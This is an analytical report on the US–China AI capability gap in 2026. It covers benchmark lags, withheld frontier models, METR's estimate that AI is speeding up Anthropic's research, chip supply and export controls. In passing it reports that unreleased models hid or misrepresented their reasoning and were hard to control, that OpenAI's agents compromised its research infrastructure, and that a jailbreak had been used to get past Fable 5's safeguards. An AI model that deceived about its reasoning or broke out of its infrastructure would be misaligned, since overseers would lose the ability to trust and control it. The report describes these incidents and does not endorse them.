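GDPx, which Kan and colleagues introduced in November, gave similar results. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, such as chip design, biology and law, chosen because a very capable model would be valuable in them. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 19.3 per cent and Fable 5.2 had scored 16.4. The best models from any other company were Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, fifth with 10.9 per cent, and Gemini 4 Neon, sixth with 10.1, so no Chinese model could have scored more than 10.1, about half of Astra's score. The American lead may have been larger than these scores show, because safety filters stopped Astra and Fable from attempting some of the tasks.

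Google was also well behind OpenAI and Anthropic on GDPx, so part of what looks like a national gap is a gap between those two companies and everyone else, which Tang's comparison of countries doesn't show. In December, a Chinese developer was much closer to Google than to OpenAI or Anthropic, at least on this test.

Chinese models had also lost some of their price advantage. Huxiu reports that GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model, scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index at an average cost of US$1.01 per task. Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 and cost US$5.08, about five times as much. Other Chinese models were cheaper, and Kan and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was still good value for people who wanted to spend very little. But for the most demanding work, it had become harder to argue, as The Decoder had in May, that customers would accept slightly weaker Chinese models because they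 cost much less.

### Whether the lag changed over the year

The lag in months seems to have held steady or shrunk a little until the summer. On the ECI, it was between five and nine months in January, depending on the edition, and about five months when Kimi K3 came out in July. AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity was shorter than in 2025. CAISI reported a higher figure of eight months in the spring but did not describe it as an increase. According to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a speaker from Artificial Analysis told a conference that open models had trailed by roughly three to nine months since the middle of 2023 and had kept pace.

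No comparable measurement exists for December. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag in late November at up to nine months, which would be near the top of the speaker's range.

Scores on version 5 suggest that the lag grew by roughly five weeks in the autumn. American models had passed 47 points before 27 October, but the best Chinese model did not reach that score until December. China took six weeks to gain a single point, which would have taken the American frontier less than a week if it had been rising at its November pace of about a point every six days. Five weeks would be enough to cancel some or all of the progress that Chinese developers had made by July, but it is smaller than the difference between two reasonable ways of calculating the lag on the day Tang spoke.

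On the ECI, the score gap more than doubled in 2025 and then held at almost eight points until May 2026. On Artificial Analysis's index, it shrank to three points in February 2026, returned to its earlier size by June and grew by another six points between October and December. Tang's statement in January that the gap "might still be widening" described the previous year well. It looked wrong for a few weeks in February, but fitted the public scores again by the end of 2026.

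## Models that US companies have not released

As the South China Morning Post worded it, Tang's warning was based on models that American companies had not released. The public indexes score only models that outsiders could test. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a good deal about their unreleased models during 2026, almost all of it after he spoke.

### Why companies hold models back

Every model exists for some time before its release. Staff often work with early versions while training continues, so a model seldom has a single completion date. The company also has to test the model for dangerous abilities and fix any faults it finds. A very large model may cost too much to run for millions of customers but still be worth running for a few thousand staff. A company may also delay a release because competitors can study a model as soon as they can use it.

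Anthropic told Axios in August that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions of its models that it does not intend to release.

These delays affect any comparison of public models:

public lag = internal lag + Chinese delay − American delay

The internal lag is the time between an American company building a model and a Chinese company building an equally good one. The American and Chinese delays are how long each company waits before releasing its model, and the public lag is the time between the two releases. If the internal lag is nine months, the Chinese delay is two months and the American delay is four, the public lag is seven months. If the American delay grows to seven months, the public lag falls to four, although Chinese companies are no faster. A shrinking public lag can therefore mean that China is catching up or that American companies have become more cautious.

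When progress is faster, a release delay of the same length also hides a larger lead in ECI points. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 points a year. At that pace, a four-month delay hides a lead of 4.7 points, and at twice that pace it would hide 9.3.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. Anthropic described it as its most capable model so far, with "a striking leap" in many benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6, and said it was withholding the model because of this increase in ability. The main worry was cybersecurity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos* that a general release would have given attackers unknown flaws to exploit in every major operating system and browser. By his account, no company had initially kept a model from the public altogether since OpenAI did so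 with GPT-2 in 2019.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive security programme. Willison quotes the company as saying that it wanted its users to have models of this class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less risky Opus model. Willison, who was not one of the partners, found the risks credible and the restriction reasonable.

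Anthropic's staff had started using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. In June, more than three months after that first internal use, it launched a newer model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5, which blocks high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, to everyone, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Comparisons of public models in April or May therefore left out the best model that Anthropic's staff were using.

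### The June suspension and the delay to Astra

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To make sure it complied, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

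The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The technique it had heard about was to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. This is only the company's account, and it had an interest in getting its products back on sale.

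On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was due back worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the controls were lifted on the condition that Anthropic look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

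The suspension is weak evidence for a hidden American lead, because Anthropic had already launched both models, but it shows that a government can lengthen the delay before release. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at Washington's request, and an executive order set up a voluntary scheme that let companies show the government a new model for up to 30 days before trusted partners received it. If the scheme added a month to every American release, the lag between publicly released American and Chinese models would shrink by a month without any Chinese progress.

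OpenAI also chose to slow the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September it announced that it would soon release Astra broadly, but that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). As with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the public would get a more limited version than some insiders and partners had.

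### Model 2 and the November reports

In August Anthropic described a model that it had no plans to release. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company's risk report described "Model 2" as a noticeable improvement for many internal tasks, and the model appeared to be more powerful than Mythos 5. Staff used both models heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. The improvement was smaller than the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Anthropic was less sure of its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains.

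Model 2 is better evidence than Mythos Preview for the SCMP version of Tang's premise, because Mythos Preview had outside users. But Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory models, so the only new thing may be that the public heard about it.

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported a much stronger claim in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. In internal tests, they said, the models had been difficult or impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

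Both companies had released new flagships that month, so their internal models were apparently far ahead of systems only a few weeks old. The sources were anonymous, however, and "far more powerful" is imprecise. People who want a company to slow down may stress how powerful its models are, and the company's investors may welcome the same description. The spokespeople Mills quoted did not say how large the lead was either. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

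Mills noted that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped to solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model behind it, so these results show that the internal models could do exceptional work. They do not show how many months ahead the models were, because a public model might have managed some of the same work with equally expert guidance and as much computing power.

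### How a hidden lead could grow

A company can use an unreleased model to help build its next one, by having it write code, run experiments, look for faults and produce training data. Competitors can't use the model in their own research until the company releases it, and then only if they can get access.

Suppose a Chinese company is nine months behind an American one and both are improving at the same speed. The American company then builds a model that doubles the speed of its research. Over the next nine months, it makes as much progress as it would have made in 18 months at the old speed, while the Chinese company makes only nine months' worth. The Chinese company then has a model as good as the one that sped up the American company's research, and its speed doubles as well. It is still nine months behind, but the American company now makes twice as much progress in nine months as it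 did before, so the gap between their models is twice as large.

In this example, the score gap doubles while the lag stays the same. The score gap would grow again if the next American model sped up research even more. The lag would grow only if the Chinese company gained less from an equally good model, for instance because it had too little computing power to use the model as heavily.

### What METR found at Anthropic

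METR, the research organisation behind the "time horizon" measure, looked for this effect inside Anthropic. Its staff were there from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

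The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) details the estimates.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
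| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The third estimate matters most for comparing countries. Anthropic could improve twice as fast partly by catching up with OpenAI, in which case the American frontier as a whole would have sped up less. METR suggested that the lower figure may also reflect earlier Anthropic scores that were too low, which would exaggerate the company's later progress, or Anthropic models that are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

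METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from going further in the next year. But they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and much of their evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Progress on less well-defined work could be slower.

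Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot fully check the conclusion. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might not have settled whether the conclusion was right.

The internal scores made the acceleration easier to see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) conceded that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single large step and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He thought the internal models ruled this out. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, a fairly small change compared with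 the uncertainty, so the case for faster progress does not rest on those models alone.

### How much faster the researchers work

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

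Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each contributed one unit of progress a year, two in total. Better methods would have to contribute three units to double the total to four with the same growth in computing power. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the necessary increase at two to three times.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally:

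research output = √(labour × experimental compute)

With the same computing power, doubling output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones, so Cotra thinks the speed-up might now have to be about tenfold. This is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally reported from using internal models.

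The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Cotra described her figure as very uncertain and people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and loosely framed questions. METR's estimate is better evidence because it is based on benchmark scores rather than people's impressions.

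### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, measures how long the company's research staff kept coding agents running. Before June, the agents ran for less total time than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

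These figures measure activity, and an agent that runs for eight hours may achieve much more or much less than a person would in that time. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but people still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. People also continued to set the research priorities. OpenAI did not expect overall progress to rise as fast as its measurements of agent use.

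OpenAI also recorded the effects of restricting its best internal model. In July it found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so it added controls and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it moved Astra to more secure research environments because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59 per cent, and other models took up about 85 per cent of the computing power this freed. Safety limits can therefore reduce the advantage a company gets from its best model, but the company may be able to continue most of its research with other models.

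### Whether the hidden lead was growing

Chinese companies also have unreleased models, and DeepSeek was apparently working on one during the January summit. Zhipu's focus on coding also gave it models suited to speeding up its own research. When a Chinese company publishes a model's parameters, its domestic competitors can also use the model in their research, whereas an internal model at Anthropic helps only Anthropic. METR studied a single American company, so its findings do not show whether AI was speeding up research more or less in China.

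Chinese developers may wait less than American ones before releasing their models, because several of them are competing to lead the open rankings. If so, American delays account for most of the difference between the public and internal lags. But without dates for when Chinese staff began using each model, this is only a reasonable guess.

In January 2026, Tang could safely assume that American companies had unreleased models, since every company works on its next model before releasing it. But he could not test those models, so he could not know how good they were or whether the delay before release was growing. The models that later supported his premise were not yet publicly known. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview six weeks after his speech, and the company described Model 2 seven months after it.

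The faster period that METR measured began in October 2025, so Anthropic may already have been speeding up when Tang spoke. But METR thought that causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, so the self-reinforcing effect was probably not yet the main reason. That explanation was more plausible by the summer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

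Whether the hidden lead grew in months depends partly on whether US companies took longer to release their models, and in some cases they did. Anthropic at first withheld Mythos Preview from the public entirely, which was very unusual, and OpenAI slowed Astra. But Anthropic also released new flagships in June and November, and the starting dates needed to calculate an average delay for 2025 and 2026 are mostly secret.

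If American companies waited longer to release their models, China's lag in public models would look shorter. Based on scores on Artificial Analysis's index, though, that lag appears to have grown by about five weeks in the autumn. If American companies were waiting longer by then, the lag in internal models grew by more than five weeks, unless Chinese companies had also begun to hold their models back for longer.

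## Computing power and research capacity

Tang gave one reason for his warning, that American models are mostly closed. On the panel later that day, Lin Junyang of Alibaba and Yao Shunyu of Tencent described conditions that could cause Chinese companies to fall behind: too few chips, customers who pay little and researchers who avoid risky projects.

### What Lin and Yao said

Lin put China's chances of taking the lead at 20 per cent, partly because he thought the United States might have 10 to 100 times as much computing power. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that OpenAI and other American companies put a huge amount of their computing power into research on the next generation of models. His side used the vast majority of its own on "just fulfilling delivery requirements", which mostly means running models for customers.

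Lin saw some advantage in being poor. He thought rich companies wasted chips on models that turned out to be useless, while poor ones had to design their algorithms and hardware to work well together. He had already missed one chance to do this. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked him whether models would still be Transformers in three years, the time a new chip would take. He replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Models were still Transformers in 2026, and he regretted not having pushed the idea harder.

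Yao thought China's chances were "actually quite high". Chinese companies had repeatedly copied foreign discoveries and then improved on them, as they had with electric vehicles. The technical obstacles he named were the lithography machines that print circuits on chips and the software that developers need to use those chips. China already had plenty of electricity and infrastructure. The domestic market was another obstacle, because Chinese businesses are less willing than American ones to pay for software, so many Chinese teams look for customers abroad. He considered all of these less important than the shortage of risk-takers. Part of the difference might disappear with time, because OpenAI had started this work in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023.

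Neither prediction shows whether the gap was growing, since someone could accept Lin's figure of 20 per cent and still expect Chinese models to stay seven months behind.

### What is left for research

Lin's point about delivery means that the gap in computing power for research can be larger than the gap in total computing power. Suppose a Chinese company has 10 units of computing power, an American company has 100, and each needs 8 to serve its customers. The Chinese company has 2 units left for research and the American company has 92, so a tenfold difference in total computing power becomes a 46-fold difference in research computing power. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how much each company needs to serve its customers.

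| Chinese company: serving customers | American company: serving customers | Chinese company: left for research | American company: left for research | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 95 | 19 |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 92 | 46 |
| 8 | 20 | 2 | 80 | 40 |
| 8 | 80 | 2 | 20 | 10 |

In the last row, the American company has ten times as much demand as the Chinese one, and the extra disadvantage disappears. Lin's argument therefore holds only if American companies have more computing power per customer, as well as more in total.

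When so little computing power is left over for research, small changes have large effects. If the Chinese company in the second row buys one more unit, its research budget rises by half. If it serves the same customers with a quarter less computing power, its research budget doubles. This gives Chinese developers a strong reason to make models that need less computing power to run, even apart from competition on price. But a popular new product that needs one more unit would halve the research budget.

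Research needs people as well as computing power, so a 46-fold advantage in computing power would produce less than a 46-fold advantage in research. Cotra assumed a formula in which labour and computing power matter equally. Under that formula, a team with 46 times the computing power of an equally large team would produce nearly seven times as much research (the square root of 46), and a team with ten times the computing power would produce about three times as much.

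### How large the difference is

Researchers compare countries by converting all their chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same arithmetic. By this measure, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The figure for China includes chips made there.

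Chinese companies own a smaller share. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts it at just over five per cent at the end of 2025 and falling, against more than 70 per cent for the five largest American cloud companies. This count leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and reaches 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world total:

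| Source of China's computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented from data centres abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 |

The largest source is also the least certain. The total could plausibly range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, and even the upper figure is slightly less than the roughly five million that Epoch AI attributes to Google alone.

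If the United States had access to all the rest, it would have about six times as much as China on ChinaTalk's central estimate and ten times as much at the low end of the range. The figures for capital spending are similar. UBS analysts cited by MEXC estimated that China's biggest internet companies spent about US$57 billion in 2025, roughly a tenth of what American companies spent. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figures of at least US$350 billion for four American companies and less than US$40 billion for China's major cloud providers. It also cites a Bank of America estimate of US$98 billion for China, which would reduce the ratio to less than four to one.

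For whole countries, then, the evidence supports the bottom of Lin's range but nothing near the top. The range fits individual companies better. OpenAI planned to spend about US$50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. That puts the 2025 budget at around US$17 billion, about 36 times what Zhipu spent on all its research that year. The largest known American and Chinese training runs of 2025 differed by a similar factor. Luong estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, and Alibaba used 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen3-Max, a 33-fold difference.

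### Whether delivery uses most of it

Zhipu's accounts do not fit Lin's description. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu spent 58 per cent of its budget on computing power for research and development, according to Epoch AI's estimates in Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026). Computing power for all purposes took no more than 70 per cent of the budget, so research must have accounted for at least about five-sixths of Zhipu's spending on computing power. Anthropic spent about US$6.8 billion on computing power in 2025, and Epoch AI cites a report that US$4.1 billion of that, or about three-fifths, went on training its models. Zhipu apparently devoted a larger share of its computing spending to research than Anthropic did, though it spent far less overall.

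Zhipu could do this because it still mostly installed models on customers' machines, so the customers supplied the chips. Its open platform, where Zhipu runs the models itself, earned 28 times as much in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Unless prices rose enormously, Zhipu must have needed much more computing power to serve its users, so Lin's description probably fitted the company better by then.

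Alibaba, where Lin worked, was in a different position in January because it also runs a large cloud business. He said his team served its cloud customers, who were very diverse. His claim is also plausible for China as a whole. Working backwards from demand, ChinaTalk estimates in the second part of its investigation that Chinese businesses use models through APIs about 40 per cent as much as American ones do. If China has a seventh of America's computing power, that use takes up nearly three times as large a share of the total in China as in America. The estimate is rough, because companies in both countries disclose little about business use.

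Low prices make the problem worse, because a company that serves many people for little money has less computing power left for research and less income to buy more. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. This supports Yao's complaint about the business market. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a large industry conference in Shanghai in July, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese customers pay for video generation but hardly at all for text, and that foreign customers had become the main source of growth.

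### Export controls and the H200

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which were about as fast as the banned chips but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. Washington banned those a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of its contemporary, the H200, but very fast memory, so it is good at running models but poor at training them. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025. The rules therefore left China better equipped to provide AI services than to do research.

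The United States agreed in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to China, but China authorised only 400,000 of the chips and by July planned to allow fewer than 200,000. An H200 is roughly one H100-equivalent, so 400,000 would add 14 per cent to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's computing power, and 200,000 would add 7 per cent.

Exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would more than double the country's total AI computing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. China could not produce that much computing power itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Council uses this to argue for keeping US export controls, but Beijing's own limits also prevented sales on that scale.

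Even the smaller purchase could matter for research. In the example above, a Chinese company whose computing power grew by 14 per cent, from 10 units to 11.4, would have 3.4 units left for research instead of 2, an increase of 70 per cent. Industry insiders thought the H200 had become too weak to train the best models, according to MEXC, but it could still serve customers, which would free newer chips for research.

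Chinese companies rent many of the newer chips they use. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers still train their best models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in data centres run by partners abroad. This is mostly legal. They judge that the controls do hurt Chinese companies, but that the companies have organised themselves around the shortage and now treat it as manageable.

### Huawei and the bottlenecks Yao named

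Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, cannot yet fill the gap. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million. On this estimate, Huawei would produce just under four per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, with an upper limit of six per cent.

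Yao was right that lithography limits Chinese chips. Because China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, its leading chipmaker, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues that a usable domestic machine was about five years away.

In 2026, though, memory limited Huawei's output more than lithography did. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy, and China makes very little of it. Huawei has been using up foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output could stay at around one per cent of Nvidia's until 2028 if it used only Chinese memory. After that, memory should become less scarce and the weakness of the chips themselves will matter more, as Yao expected.

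Tang also named software as a problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs. According to MEXC, DeepSeek tried Huawei and other Chinese chips for its main model in 2025, found the results disappointing and switched to Nvidia for some of the work. Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, told AFP that developers need two to four times as much computing power to train a model on Chinese chips, according to The Standard.

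In an interview discussed in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that China could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many, since AI work is easy to divide between them. Huawei is taking a similar approach. At the Shanghai conference it showed a system that joins 8,192 chips into one machine, and China's cheap electricity lowers the cost of running it. But Huang sells chips and wants permission to sell more of them in China, and Huawei cannot yet make as many as his suggestion requires. Graylin and colleagues also found that large systems do more to speed up training than to cut the cost of each answer, so delivery, which Lin said took most of his computing power, would remain expensive.

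The shortage is visible in individual data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is seven per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### The case for efficiency

Chinese models were much less far behind than computing power alone would predict. OpenAI's spending on computing power grows about threefold a year and Anthropic's about fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At those rates, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power has what the leader had 20 to 25 months earlier. Even if computing power grew tenfold a year, as Li told the panel it did at every leading company, the lag would be 12 months. Chinese models' measured lag on the ECI was between five and nine months in January.

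Chinese developers made up the difference partly by copying proven methods and partly by using their chips better. Luong argues that scarcity encouraged them to look for alternatives to larger models. DeepSeek's R1, for example, popularised very large "mixture-of-experts" models among open developers. These models save a great deal of computation by using only some of their parameters for each piece of text. DeepSeek had not invented the technique, which also supports Yao's view that Chinese companies are better at improving ideas than at coming up with them.

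In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provided American evidence for the importance of efficiency. It included figures on how well Anthropic's models predict text after their initial training. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in capability, so the amount of computing power used to train a model had become a poor guide to how capable it was.

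The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic publishes its loss curves in a rare move, exposing three generations of powerful internal models") that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, predicted text equally well after initial training. Yet their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, rose from 130 to 140.5, so the improvement must have come from the later stages of training. Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

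That is less than seven times what Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, and a Chinese company could afford it. If the chips at Horinger worked at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. If Chinese chips needed four times as much computing power, as in Su's worst case, the work would take about 20 weeks. The word "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

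Kaplan added that computing power was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to try out ideas, generate training data and run reinforcement learning. If a frontier model needs only a moderately large training run, the ability to afford enormous ones explains less of the American lead. Research capacity then explains more of it, because somebody has to find the better algorithms first, and a company with more computing power left for research can test more of them. Lin was worried about this difference in research capacity.

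Zhipu and MiniMax both used much more computing power for experiments and other research than for their final training runs, as did OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that the Chinese companies still needed this computing power for research even though they borrowed ideas.

Some new methods also work better at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which mixture-of-experts makes a small training run only 1.1 times as efficient but a very large one four times as efficient. A company that can afford only small experiments might reject such a method, and one that can afford only modest training runs would gain less from it. Tang hoped that greater "intelligence efficiency" would help China, but a method like this would help the richer side more.

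### Whether the gap should grow

A large difference in computing power does not by itself mean the AI gap will widen. If both sides' computing power grows at the same rate, the side with a tenth as much should stay about the same number of months behind. For the lag to grow, the ratio between the two has to grow, or Chinese companies have to become worse at making up for having less.

The gap in computing power probably grew in 2026. Huawei's expected output and 400,000 H200s would give China about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, less than six per cent of what Nvidia was expected to produce that year and well below China's existing share of about an eighth. Smaller Chinese chipmakers, smuggling and rented computing power would add to this, but probably not enough to keep China's share from falling. Bloomberg Intelligence expected American capital spending to rise above US$400 billion in 2026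 and China's to stay flat.

The leading American developers' computing power was growing even faster than their country's total. Anthropic spent nearly US$10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, about twice what Zhipu raised in its September funding round. They may not keep growing this fast. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI have grown faster than the world's supply because most AI chips still do other work. Once they use a much larger share, they can grow only about as fast as manufacturers make new chips.

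It is harder to estimate how much a growing difference would lengthen the lag. If American companies' advantage doubled from tenfold to twentyfold, computing power alone would put Chinese companies another six to eight months behind. But a tenfold advantage should already have produced a lag of 20 to 25 months, and the average has been only seven. If Chinese companies kept making up about two-thirds of the expected lag, the doubling would add only about two months. This estimate is very rough, but such a slow increase would be easy to miss in the public scores, because one good Chinese release can shorten the lag by as much in a day.

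## Tang Jie's later forecasts

In June 2026, Tang predicted in a four-word reply to Elon Musk that a Chinese model would soon match Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's new flagship.

### The exchange with Musk

On 18 June, an X user asked Teortaxes, an independent researcher who blogs about AI, when a Chinese model would reach Fable's level. Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 that week, and the US government had just cut off foreign access to Fable 5. Teortaxes placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and thought China was about seven months behind, according to 华尔街见闻's *网友提问“中国大模型何时达到Fable级别？”* (2026) ("A user asks when Chinese models will reach Fable's level"). Teortaxes estimated that Anthropic's Mythos had reached its preview stage in early February, and so expected a Chinese model to reach the full Fable level in November or December.

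Musk answered "Probably Q1", meaning the first quarter of 2027. Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

The first two forecasts may differ largely because they start from different dates. Seven months after Fable 5's public launch in June is January 2027, which falls in the quarter Musk predicted. Teortaxes started from an earlier model that outsiders could not yet use. If Tang meant the end of 2026, a Chinese company had a little under seven months from the launch to match Fable 5, only slightly less than the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI had measured.

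Musk then qualified his answer, saying that Chinese companies could catch up on benchmarks fairly easily, but that matching Fable in "true usefulness" by the first quarter would be impressive. 财联社's *中国大模型何时能达Fable级别？* (2026) ("When will Chinese models reach Fable's level?") gives that phrase in English. Musk added that Anthropic focused on real intelligence, which showed in its revenue rather than its scores.

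GLM-5.2's results gave Musk some support. The model came within a point of Opus 4.8 on FrontierSWE, a test of long programming tasks, but got only half of Opus 4.8's score on the harder SWE-Marathon. Tang had complained in January about high scores that bring users no benefit, but in his reply he did not say whether he meant scores or usefulness.

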